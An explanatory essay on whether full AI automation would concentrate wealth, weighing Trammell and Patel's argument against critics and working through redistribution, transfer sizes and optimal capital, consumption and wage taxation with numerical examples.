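Inequality could keep growing for generations after full automation, but only if some families went on saving more of their income, or earning more on their savings, than everyone else. Trammell and Patel argued that this is likely in a widely discussed essay of 29 December 2025. Without heavy redistribution, they expect nearly everything to end up belonging to the people who were richest when machines took over, or to their heirs. The argument has five premises:

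- Capital comes to replace labour in almost everything people buy.
- The return on capital stops falling as capital accumulates.
- The rich save a larger part of their income and earn higher returns.
- Inheritance preserves the resulting gap.
- Wars, failed investments and spendthrift heirs break up fewer fortunes than they used to.

### Piketty's claim about the past

Much of this comes from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that inequality tends to grow until a large shock destroys fortunes. If capital earns 5% and the economy grows by 1.5%, a family can spend two-thirds of its capital income and its wealth will still grow faster than average income. Large fortunes may also earn higher returns than small ones. Between 1980 and 2010, the biggest American university endowments had the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and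 a wider choice of investments.

These advantages widen income gaps only if capital keeps a large share of income as it accumulates. The capital share is the return on capital multiplied by the ratio of capital to income. If capital is worth six years of national income and earns 5%, its share is 30%. Suppose capital grows to 12 years of income. At an elasticity of substitution of 2, the return falls to about 3.5% and the capital share rises to 42%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the return falls to 1.25% and the share drops to 15%.

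Piketty assumed an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and most economists rejected his theory because nearly all estimates are lower. Trammell and Patel add that if labour had not been a bottleneck, capital could have grown on its own, and each major invention would have permanently raised the growth rate. Instead, growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

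According to Trammell and Patel, Piketty's only evidence that capital substitutes easily for labour was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output, and a lower capital share, in the mid-twentieth century. If the elasticity of substitution were below 1, scarcer capital should have had a higher share. But both countries regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades. And after correcting for housing, depreciation and the prices of capital goods, Rognlie found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions.

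### How quickly a gap could grow

Suppose machines do all the work and capital earns 20% a year after depreciation. Two families start with $1 million each. One reinvests 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 18% a year, and the other reinvests 50%, so its wealth grows by 10%. After 30 years the first family has $143 million and the second has $17 million.

In general, the ratio of their wealth after $t$ years is

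$$\frac{W_A(t)}{W_B(t)} = \frac{W_A(0)}{W_B(0)}\left(\frac{1+s_A r_A}{1+s_B r_B}\right)^t$$

where $s$ is the fraction of income each family reinvests and $r$ is its return. The table shows how this ratio changes over 30 years.

| Fraction reinvested | Return | Growth of wealth | Change in the wealth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 20% and 20% | 14% and 14% | None |
| 70% and 70% | 25% and 20% | 17.5% and 14% | 2.5-fold |
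| 90% and 50% | 20% and 20% | 18% and 10% | 8.2-fold |
| 90% and 50% | 25% and 20% | 22.5% and 10% | 25-fold |

With equal saving rates and returns, a family that starts ten times richer stays ten times richer, although the gap in dollars grows. Full automation therefore doesn't make inequality grow without limit by itself. Trammell and Patel agree, and would expect the income Gini to settle at a high level, for example 0.95, if everyone had the same saving rate, return and tax rate, and nobody suffered a shock. The highest Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

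The widening gap also depends on the high return. If capital earned 5%, the ratio of wealth between a family that reinvests 90% of its returns and one that reinvests 50% would grow only 1.8-fold in 30 years.

Families who save equally and have the same opportunities can also grow apart in wealth because they take different risks. Suppose an investment has an even chance each year of doubling or of losing 60%. Its average return is 20%, but a family that invested everything in it every year would typically lose about 11% of its wealth a year. A family that invested a third of its wealth each year and held the rest in cash would typically gain about 3% a year. Trammell and Patel argue that over a long enough time, nearly all wealth would belong to families who chose their risks in roughly this way.

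### Would the return stay high enough?

Albrecht argues that investors stop adding capital once its return no longer covers depreciation plus compensation for waiting. This is also an objection to the idea that wealth would concentrate endlessly. If depreciation is 30% a year, which Albrecht considers plausible for advanced AI hardware, and investors require 3% for waiting, a data centre would have to earn at least 33% of its value every year to attract further investment, however many data centres already existed. For the families in the example to earn 20% after depreciation, it would have to earn 50%.

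Albrecht's objection is strong as long as each new machine is less useful than the last. It is weaker in an AK economy, where the return on capital doesn't depend on how much capital there is, so machines that cleared the 33% threshold once would keep clearing it. The dispute is then mostly about whether labour, land or energy stays scarce. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income today and think their share may stay small for a long time. But they expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, and who owned the land would then matter more than who had saved most.

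Ownership could also become concentrated even if the total capital stock stopped growing. Albrecht's benchmark assumes that all savers are equally patient. If some families were happy to hold capital at a return of 3% and others wanted 5%, the more patient families would gradually buy out the rest.

On 9 January 2026, the day after Albrecht's critique appeared, Trammell and Patel added a definition to their essay. By "full automation" they mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work and even earn very high wages. Their conclusion is therefore conditional on full automation in this sense, and the definition does not answer Albrecht's point about the transition. An economy could spend decades with a rising capital share while workers still mattered.

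### How wages hold concentration back

As long as people earn wages, those who own nothing can save and buy capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) notes that economists have included workers' saving in models of distribution since Luigi Pasinetti's work in 1962. Even a modest labour share can make a large difference to who owns capital in the long run.

Suppose one group lives only on capital income and reinvests 90% of it, while everyone else reinvests 50% of both their wages and their capital income. If labour's share of income stays constant, the division of capital between the two groups eventually settles as follows, whatever the return on capital.

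| Labour share | Capital owned by wage earners | Wage earners' part of total income |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | 90% |
| 20% | 31% | 45% |
| 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Capital ownership therefore concentrates without limit only if the labour share is practically zero, but it can become severely concentrated at higher labour shares. The result depends heavily on how much wage earners can save. If they reinvested only 10% of their income, they would own 3% of capital at a labour share of 20%.

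Some critics expect labour to keep a substantial share because people will still want human work. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that robot-made goods will be too ordinary to impress anyone, making human work more valuable. Trammell replies to this kind of argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A product can be unique and scarce and still lose its share of spending, because others invent new things to buy. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, even though its maker could restrict the supply. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing alternatives to human services in the same way.

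This argument is reasonable but relies on an analogy between people and products. Trammell accepts that people may never enjoy watching machines as much as they enjoy watching Lionel Messi, and told Patel in a June 2026 interview that the capital share "could go either way". But a labour share that stayed above zero because of a few star performers would do little for everyone else.

Wages also help poor countries catch up with rich ones. For about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely because imported machines and methods made their underused labour more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that if production no longer needed labour, each country's relative income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Owning natural resources would help some countries, but even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources,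 they would receive only about 5% of world income from them if the resources' share of income stayed at today's level.

### Would the rich keep saving more?

Rich people have historically saved a larger part of their income than poor people. Piketty thought this was because the rich need to spend a smaller part of their income on necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, since saving rates keep rising with income even among people who are already rich. They argue that the reason hardly matters, because if almost all income comes from capital, people who persistently save more will eventually be among the richest. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, the economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled a related effect, in which saving depends on wealth and a shift of income towards capital can sustain itself.

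How fast inequality grows depends largely on whether saving habits last within a family. If the family that reinvests 90% did so for four generations of 30 years, and the other always reinvested 50%, the ratio of their wealth would grow more than 4,500-fold. If instead each generation of each family were equally likely to reinvest 90% or 50%, the typical gap between two families that started equal would be only about eightfold after 120 years. Inequality would still increase, but much more slowly, and families would often change places in the wealth ranking.

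Trammell and Patel reply that legal arrangements can preserve wealth even if heirs are not inclined to save. A family trust can pay descendants an income without letting them spend the capital, and AI systems may make such commitments easier to enforce. American charitable foundations must usually spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but with a 20% return they could still reinvest three-quarters of their income. The wealth of a trust or foundation committed to saving could grow faster than that of most families.

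### Would they keep earning higher returns?

Rich investors earn higher returns partly because finding and checking good investments has a fixed cost. Paying $1 million for advice makes sense for someone with $1 billion to invest, but not for someone with $10,000. Trammell and Patel also expect rich investors to keep their better access to young private firms, because a new AI company's value depends on technology that outsiders struggle to assess and that its owners want to keep secret.

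AI could also narrow the gap by making it easier to value such companies or to pool small savings into large funds. Trammell and Patel accept this and describe the outcome as a race between better financial services and the growing importance of secret technology. They think the advantage is unlikely to vanish entirely. Even a small advantage would matter, since a return of 25% instead of 20% would raise the wealth ratio 2.5-fold in 30 years.

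Today, people with little money can also become richer than established investors by founding new firms. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, since the owners of those systems would then receive the founders' gains.

### Inheritance and shocks

Today, even children who inherit nothing can earn a living and save. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, a child's position would depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could practically never recover. But dividing fortunes among many heirs would slow the concentration of wealth. If the family with $143 million divided it among four children and the family with $17 million had only one child, each of the four would be about twice as rich as the single heir.

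Shocks matter even more over long periods. If 4.5% of families lost their fortunes each year, a quarter of fortunes would survive 30 years and 1% would survive a century. If trusts and a more stable world cut the risk to 1% a year, 37% would survive a century.

Turnover among households can keep inequality stable even when some households persistently earn higher returns than others. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models households whose returns differ by about as much as researchers have measured, and replaces a small proportion of them each year with newcomers who own little. Without extra taxes, the wealth Gini settles near 0.63, and the top 1% own about 24% of the wealth.

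But this stability depends on conditions that Trammell and Patel expect to disappear. In Wossnig's model, labour remains necessary and wage earners keep buying shares, which helps limit the concentration of wealth. The result could be very different if nobody earned wages and heirs received whole fortunes. Still, Wossnig's result shows that unequal returns alone are not enough to make inequality grow without limit.

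The premise that shocks will become rarer is probably the most speculative of the five. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could use AI to make the world more stable, but a technology that replaced all human work could also cause the kind of upheaval that has destroyed fortunes in the past.

### Would people still own the capital?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that growing inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but only if several unstated assumptions also hold. These are that humanity survives and keeps control of its decisions, that people rather than AI systems remain the main owners of capital, and that property rights hold without limit, perhaps even for owners of whole galaxies.

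Mowshowitz thinks these conditions are unlikely to last once AI systems are far more capable than people. If AI systems could own property, they would make the best investments and eventually own nearly everything. They would also not need to spend on food or housing, and the wealth of an AI that reinvested all its income would grow faster than even that of the family that reinvests 90%. If the law barred AI systems from owning property, they would find it hard to trade, although they would do most of the economy's work. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine that such powerful AI would still be under human control and the property law of 2025.

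This is a strong objection to the essay as a forecast, but not a reason to expect equality. If AI systems owned the capital, people as a group would have little wealth, so its distribution among them would matter less. If a small group controlled the AI systems, wealth could be even more concentrated than saving rates alone would make it. If democracies kept control while inequality headed towards extremes, Mowshowitz expects they would redistribute on a massive scale.

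### Taxing capital before and after full automation

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a highly progressive tax on capital, ideally a global one. Albrecht argues that such a tax would partly fall on workers as long as production needs them. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they invest less until the return before tax rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A global tax would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still spend their income instead of investing it.

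Suppose capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Savers require a 5% annual return after tax, and capital depreciates by 10% a year, so without a tax firms pay 15% of capital's value each year to use it. A 50% tax on the return after depreciation raises that cost to 20%. In the long run, wages fall by 17%. The lost wages equal 10.5% of the economy's original output, but the tax raises only 8.3%, so workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. If capital's share were 60%, wages would fall by 35%.

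This calculation assumes that savers respond fully, which could take a long time. Owners would bear more of the tax over a few years, or if rich families kept saving at a lower return. Under full automation, the harm to wages would matter little because wages would be a negligible part of income. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would still slow growth, and more than it would today, because growth would then depend on saving.

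Other critics asked why governments shouldn't tax spending instead. In a partial concession added on 3 January 2026, Trammell and Patel wrote that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving in an AK economy, because it would take the same fraction of spending whenever people spent. It could also reduce inequality in what people can consume. But it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated, so they still favour a tax that rises with wealth if the concern is economic power.

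### Growing gaps and rising living standards

In the worked example, the family that falls behind becomes 17 times richer in 30 years. It also spends more than the thriftier family for the first 23 years, starting at $100,000 a year compared with $20,000. A wealth gap can therefore grow while both families' living standards rise, and even, at first, while the richer family consumes less.

About a quarter of Americans have no capital, so even a 20% return would earn them nothing. Under full automation, they would depend on wages, relatives, charity or the state. Forethought's essay argues that wages could rise even while labour's share fell towards zero, because people would still gain from trading with machines. But it also allows that wages could fall to zero, in which case people without capital could be poor even if the average income were high.

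Mowshowitz thinks absolute living standards matter most, and that a very small tax could secure them in such a rich economy. If total income were 100 times today's, sharing 1% of it equally would give everyone today's average income. Patel finds it hard to justify some people's heirs owning galaxies, even if everyone else were rich. Mowshowitz does not object to this in itself, and cites a review in *Nature* that did not find inequality to be generally bad for well-being or mental health. However, that evidence comes from existing societies, and no country has recorded an income Gini close to 0.95.

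Relative wealth would still determine who got the things that machines can't make more of, such as natural beaches or homes in the most popular places. It could also determine who had political influence, which Mowshowitz considers the best reason to worry about inequality. A payment large enough to make everyone comfortable would not solve that problem if a few families owned nearly all the capital.

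## How large a transfer would keep workers from losing?

As long as production still needs people, workers' total income can rise even as their share falls, if the economy grows fast enough. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok uses this to estimate the transfer that would keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. That transfer can be as small as a few percent of GDP even if labour's share collapses, provided AI also makes the economy grow very fast.

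### The break-even labour share

Suppose that output per person would grow at a yearly rate of $g_0$ without AI and grows at $g$ with it, and that labour's share starts at $s_0$. After $T$ years, workers as a group earn exactly what they would have earned without AI if their share has fallen to

$$s^* = s_0\left(\frac{1+g_0}{1+g}\right)^{T}$$

This is the break-even share. If labour's actual share, $s$, is lower, a transfer of $s^* - s$ of GDP makes up the difference.

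Tabarrok assumes 2% growth without AI and a starting labour share of 60%. If AI raises growth to 5%, the economy after ten years is 34% larger than it would have been without AI, so labour's share can fall to 45% (60 divided by 1.34) before workers as a group lose anything. At 10% growth, the economy after ten years is more than twice as large as without AI, and labour's break-even share is 28%.

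The table shows Tabarrok's three scenarios, followed by a harder case in which labour's share falls to 45% but growth barely increases.

| After ten years | Growth | Labour share | Break-even share | Transfer (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few workers and adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59.3% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | 48.9% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |
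| Harder case | 2.5% | 45% | 57.1% | 12.1% |

Tabarrok finds the scenario with 10% growth the most surprising, because labour gets less than a quarter of GDP and the transfer is still only 5.3%. After ten years of 10% annual growth in output per person, the economy would be 2.6 times as large as today's. But without the transfer, workers would receive 22.9% of it, almost exactly what they earn now.

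In the harder case, the transfer must be more than twice as large, even though labour's share of income is nearly twice as high. Tabarrok accepts that redistribution becomes very difficult if AI cuts labour's share without speeding up growth.

The size of the transfer also depends on how quickly labour's share falls. If the share dropped to 22.9% after five years instead of ten, the economy would have had less time to grow, and the transfer in that year would be 18% of GDP. If the share then stayed at 22.9% and growth continued at 10%, the transfer would shrink to zero by about the thirteenth year. The transfer needed in year ten can therefore be much smaller than the transfers needed in earlier years.

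Growth of 10% is also far above what most economists expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, economists predicted that American output would stay close to its historical trend until 2030, and gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress in AI. Even with rapid progress, the experts in the survey expected growth of only about 4% a year. At that rate, the break-even share after ten years is 49%. AI has advanced quickly since the survey, so their answers might differ now.

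Some evidence suggests that workers can gain while their share falls. Makridis and Johnston report in ProMarket that American industries more exposed to generative AI had large gains in output, employment and wages between 2017 and 2024. Workers received about 29 cents of each dollar of AI-driven output growth, well above the break-even point, at which they would receive none of it. If AI made the economy 34% larger and workers got 29% of the addition, labour's share would be 52%, compared with a break-even share of 45%. But the gains began well before ChatGPT was widely known, so generative AI may not have caused all of them.

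### What the total hides

Break-even is a low standard. In the scenario with 10% growth, the break-even transfer, 5.3% of GDP, would let workers' income rise by 22% in ten years, the same rise as without AI. Over the same period, capital owners' income would grow to 4.7 times its current level, even if they paid for the whole transfer. Giving workers 60% of the larger economy would take a transfer of 37% of GDP.

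Totals also leave out how work and pay are spread between people. Tabarrok points out in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026) that 40% unemployment sounds catastrophic and a three-day working week sounds wonderful, although both cut work by about the same amount. If total labour income stayed on its no-AI path, the break-even formula would give a transfer of zero in both cases. Everyone on a three-day week would earn what they would have earned without AI, but 40% unemployment would leave some people earning nothing while those still working earned two-thirds more.

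Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030 has a similar problem. Workers as a group almost exactly break even, but total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower than without AI, while total pay in other occupations is higher by nearly the same amount. They estimate that restoring the cognitive occupations to their no-AI income would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security (public pensions) and Medicare (public health insurance for older people) combined.

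This probably overstates what the workers themselves lose. An accountant who becomes an electrician no longer counts towards pay in cognitive occupations, but may be earning more than before. But a transfer based on the average loss would give too little to people without a job and too much to those who kept theirs.

The economy's gain in this scenario is almost three times the cognitive occupations' loss, so there is enough to compensate them. Much less would be left over in another plausible case that Korinek and colleagues describe. In that case, AI is about as capable and widespread as in their substantial scenario, but nearly all of its use replaces workers, no new tasks appear, displaced people are slow to find other work and capital is slow to expand. GDP rises by only 7.2%, and compensating the cognitive occupations would take 84% of the gain. The transfer would be about 6% of GDP,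 less than in the extreme scenario, but it would leave little for anyone else and would probably be harder to agree on.

Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology. They add that when Chinese imports displaced American workers, compensation mostly did not happen on its own.

### Transfers from workers who gain to workers who lose

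*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) examines transfers between groups of workers. In its model, building AI requires some workers, such as machine-learning engineers, who are also useful in the rest of the economy. Their pay rises faster than GDP because AI firms and other employers compete for them. A second group does work that AI can replace, such as customer service or routine coding. Employers won't pay them more than the price of using AI instead, so their wages fall as AI becomes cheaper. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it, and its pay grows in line with GDP.

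Jackson and Kanik leave out the third group when they calculate taxes. In a simple version of their model, the other two groups are the same size, only the builders can make AI, and everyone earns 100 when AI first becomes worth using. If AI's productivity then rises by a factor of $A$, the builders earn $100\sqrt{A}$ and the replaceable workers earn $100/\sqrt{A}$. The last two columns show the tax on builders' wages that would achieve each of two aims.

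| AI productivity | Builders' wage | Replaceable workers' wage | Tax that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax that shares the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 300 | 33 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 400 | 25 | 19% | 47% |

Whether AI makes redistribution easier or harder could depend on the government's aim. The tax rate needed to preserve the replaceable workers' old living standard rises at first and then falls, because the builders' income eventually grows much faster than those workers' losses. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax rate that keeps rising, because the gap between the two groups' wages keeps widening.

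All income in this version goes to workers, and the total rises from 200 to 250 when AI becomes four times as productive. The break-even formula gives a transfer of zero, but keeping the replaceable workers' income at 100 requires a transfer of 50 out of 250, or 20% of output.

People who retrain as builders earn the higher wage, but their retraining does not help those who stay behind catch up. While AI is replacing workers, the ratio between the two wages depends on AI's productivity and on how firms make AI, not on how many people are in each group.

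Jackson and Kanik then suppose that a single company controls AI. It charges more and sells less, which slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages but also reduces total output. A tax on its profits cannot pay for full compensation at first, because wage losses begin immediately while profits are still very small. In the simple version, even a 100% profit tax would not raise enough until AI was about 5.9 times as productive as when firms began to use it. Until then, the government would also have to tax the builders.

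These results depend on the strong assumption that everyone keeps working the same amount whatever the tax. In reality, highly paid engineers could work less or move abroad. The model also has no capital, although Jackson and Kanik suggest that owners of chips, energy and other scarce inputs would gain as AI engineers do. A tax on AI engineers alone would miss most of the gains if owners received them instead.

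### What faster growth would do for public budgets

If AI made the economy larger, governments might be able to pay for transfers without raising tax rates. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how much room the US federal government would have to do this. They start from Congressional Budget Office forecasts, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% after 30 years. They then add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth in private business, or a full point in the more dramatic cases, and vary who receives the extra income.

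| Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt compared with forecast (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to current income | +16% | −39 |
| Richest fifth only | +16% | −49 |
| Richest fifth only, with 2% fewer people in work | +16% | −49 |
| Capital owners in the richest fifth, with 6% fewer people in work | +35% | −49 |
| Richest fifth, from both work and capital | +35% | −94 |

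Greater inequality improves the budget in these estimates, because the richest fifth of households pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, against an average of 20.6%. A higher capital share worsens it, because Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect only about 15% of the extra capital income. This is why doubling the boost to productivity does not lower the debt any further when all the gains go to capital. The 15% is a rough figure that combines lightly taxed new investment, more heavily taxed profits and an allowance for evasion.

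Much of the improvement might never happen. When everyone gains in proportion, 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Under current law, for example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices but not wages, so retirees fall behind workers when wages grow faster than prices. Dynan and colleagues say the improvement would be at least partly illusory if politicians kept spending and taxes in line with GDP, as they mostly have in the past.

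Even the full 49-point reduction in the debt ratio could pay for transfers of only about 1.6% of GDP a year, less than the 2.7% in Tabarrok's mildest scenario. This assumes that the interest rate on federal debt roughly equals the economy's growth rate, so that spending an extra 1% of GDP every year adds about 30 points to the debt ratio over 30 years. With these transfers, debt would still reach 175% of GDP.

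Supporting people without wages could cost far more than compensating workers for a fall in labour's share of income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

Tabarrok suggests that governments could provide much of the compensation by cutting taxes on work. Federal payroll taxes raise about 6% of GDP, and a broad consumption tax could replace them. But if labour's share fell from 60% to 22.9% and tax rates stayed the same, payroll taxes would raise about 2.3% of GDP. Abolishing them would then cover less than half of the 5.3% transfer, and workers would also pay part of the new consumption tax.

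### How far can labour's share fall before tax revenue drops?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that fears for the tax base are overblown. It starts with a labour share of 57% and annual tax revenue of $4.7 trillion, and assumes that GDP keeps growing at its 2004–2024 average rate. On these assumptions, revenue would fall below $4.7 trillion only if labour's share dropped to about 52% within one year, 47% within two years or 21% within ten. ITIF considers such a drop implausible because it expects displaced workers to find other jobs.

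The arithmetic is reasonable, but $4.7 trillion is the wrong threshold. ITIF's growth rate includes inflation, and with 2% inflation the same number of dollars would buy 18% less after ten years. The economy would also be much larger by then, so revenue at ITIF's ten-year threshold would be only about 11% of GDP, down from 17% at the start. A government could therefore be in serious trouble long before its revenue fell in dollar terms. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the tax base may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

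In another respect, ITIF's method is too pessimistic. It subtracts a 17% tax on the income that labour loses but leaves out the tax that capital owners would pay on it. On this basis, the 37-point drop in labour's share in Tabarrok's scenario with 10% growth would cost the government about 6% of GDP in revenue, more than the transfer itself. If the government instead collected Dynan and colleagues' 15% from the new capital income, the loss would be less than 1% of GDP.

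## What should governments tax when wages shrink?

As wages shrink, governments would have to raise more of their revenue from consumption, rents or capital. Korinek and Lockwood would start with consumption and rents, because taxing them does little to discourage investment. They would turn to capital if AI systems came to use most of what the economy produces. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital under full automation, because a flat consumption tax would leave ownership concentrated.

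Budgets could come under strain long before wages disappear. Most countries in the European Union tax labour more heavily than capital, and pay for health care and education out of taxes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models how automation would affect these countries' budgets if tax rates stayed the same. In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, yet the deficit before interest payments rises by nearly 1% of output.

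Almost all of that increase comes from the gap between the two tax rates. If a country taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%, moving 5% of output from workers to owners costs the government 1% of output in revenue. Bastani and colleagues assume that people want more health care and education as they get richer, so public services don't shrink relative to the economy and can't offset the lost revenue. If governments instead kept public services at their original level, the deficit would fall by 1.5% of output. In the main scenario, Slovakia's and Greece's deficits grow by over three times as much as those of the Netherlands and Luxembourg, mainly because Slovakia and Greece have a wider gap between labour and capital taxes. Governments could close the gap by taxing capital more, but economists have traditionally advised against that.

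### The case against taxing the normal return

The best-known argument for taxing only wages comes from a 1976 paper by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel, 2024) explains it. The argument assumes that people work in the first half of life and live off their savings in the second. A tax on wages redistributes from high earners to low earners, but it discourages some work. A tax on the return to savings also discourages work, because people work partly to pay for their later years, and it discourages saving as well. The government can therefore redistribute the same amount with less economic harm by taxing wages alone.

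The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that how much people work doesn't affect how they want to divide their spending between goods, or between now and later. The second is that people differ only in what they can earn, and nobody starts out with wealth. The second assumption fits an automated economy badly, because most inequality there would come from wealth.

A tax on the return to savings reduces their final value by a larger percentage the longer the money is saved. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and a 20% tax on the return reduces this to 4%. Money saved for ten years then buys 9% less than it would have without the tax, and money saved for 50 years buys 38% less. If full automation raised the return to 20%, the same tax rate would mean that savings buy 29% less after ten years and 82% less after 50. The same tax on capital income could therefore discourage saving much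 more in a fast-growing economy than it does today.

In the mid-1980s, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately concluded that governments should eventually stop taxing capital altogether. In Judd's model this was true even if the government cared only about workers who owned no capital. The reasoning resembles Albrecht's objection to a global capital tax, that workers end up paying it through lower wages.

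### Does the best tax on capital fall to zero?

Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, re-examined both models and found that the famous conclusion doesn't follow from them. In Judd's model, capitalists do all the saving, workers spend everything they get, and the government taxes capitalists to pay workers. Judd assumed that under the best policy the economy settles into a steady state in which everyone still consumes something. Straub and Werning proved that in many cases it doesn't.

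The outcome depends on how capitalists react to an expected future tax. They might save less because saving will pay less, or save more because the tax will make them poorer and they want to prepare for it. If the second reaction is stronger, the government can raise wages by announcing that the tax will rise, because capitalists build up more capital in the meantime. The best policy is then a tax that keeps rising. Straub and Werning write that economists widely consider this case the more plausible one. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, also traces Judd's result to an unstated assumption about how saving responds to taxes.

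In Straub and Werning's simulations, the annual tax approaches 5% of wealth within 20 to 30 years, about half of the return on capital at that point. When the second reaction is stronger, the tax then climbs, and in one example it reaches about 85% of wealth a year after roughly two centuries. When the first reaction is stronger, the tax eventually falls to zero, but it can take centuries to drop below 1% of wealth. Even a 1% tax is substantial, since it takes a quarter of a 4% return.

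These simulations are a poor argument for very high taxes. They assume that everyone believes promises about tax rates centuries ahead, and the theorem behind the rising tax gives no weight to capitalists' welfare. On the path with rising taxes, the capital stock eventually shrinks to the minimum the economy can survive on, and workers consume almost nothing. This is optimal only because the model discounts the distant future so heavily. But after Straub and Werning's proof, Chamley's and Judd's models no longer justify treating a zero tax on capital as the default.

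Their models also rule out consumption taxes, because a government could use one to take existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood allow consumption taxes, which is an important reason they reach a different conclusion about capital.

### A consumption tax is a wage tax plus a levy on wealth

Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings and earns $50,000. With a 25% consumption tax added to shop prices, the $150,000 buys goods worth $120,000. If the government instead took 20% of both the wages and the savings, the remaining $120,000 would buy the same goods. If the money doubles in value before the person spends it, it buys $240,000 of goods under either system.

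In general, a constant consumption tax of $\tau_C$ has the same effect as a wage tax and a one-time levy on existing wealth, both at the rate

$$\tau = \frac{\tau_C}{1+\tau_C}$$

The government receives the levy immediately but would have collected the consumption tax over many years, so it has to invest the difference. The tax rate also has to stay constant, because people who expected it to rise would spend sooner.

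For a worker with no savings, a consumption tax is equivalent to a wage tax. But it also taxes existing wealth when that wealth is spent, which makes it useful when wages shrink because it reaches people who live on capital. It adds no extra penalty on new saving, because someone who can earn 5% by waiting a year can still buy 5% more goods at any constant tax rate.

Korinek and Lockwood use this to argue that a government could replace any tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax, collect the same revenue, and make some people better off and nobody worse off. Their proof assumes that everyone earns the same return and can borrow freely, and that people's relative earning power stays the same for life. They acknowledge that some people could lose if these conditions don't hold. For example, a person who can't borrow might pay more for everything and gain little from a higher return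 on savings.

Korinek and Lockwood's rule is to keep raising the consumption tax until an extra dollar is worth no more, on average, to people who started with little wealth than to people who started with a lot. If most inequality comes from wealth, this can mean a very large consumption tax combined with subsidies for work. They treat this result as a guide to the direction of reform and say it would be hard to put into practice.

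### How much can wage taxes raise?

A higher wage tax collects more from each dollar of pay, but people also work less. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the point at which the two effects balance. Let $a$ be the capital share and $e$ the labour supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which people cut their work when their pay after tax falls by 1%. At a tax rate $\tau$, output is proportional to $(1-\tau)^{e(1-a)}$, and the government collects a fraction $(1-a)\tau$ of it. Revenue is highest when

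$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{1+e(1-a)}$$

and at that rate it equals the following fraction of output:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{1-a}{1+e(1-a)}$$

The table uses an elasticity of 0.5.

| Capital share | Wage tax that raises most | Maximum revenue (% of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 55% | 82% | 37% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |

All American taxes together raise about 25% of GDP. At this elasticity, wage taxes alone could not raise that much if labour's share fell below about 29%. In Tabarrok's scenario with 10% growth, where labour receives 22.9% of GDP, wage taxes could raise at most about 20% of GDP.

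Revenue could still grow in absolute terms. If output rose fivefold while the capital share went from 40% to 90%, maximum revenue would be slightly higher than before. But public services that employ people, and transfers that keep up with average incomes, would also cost more.

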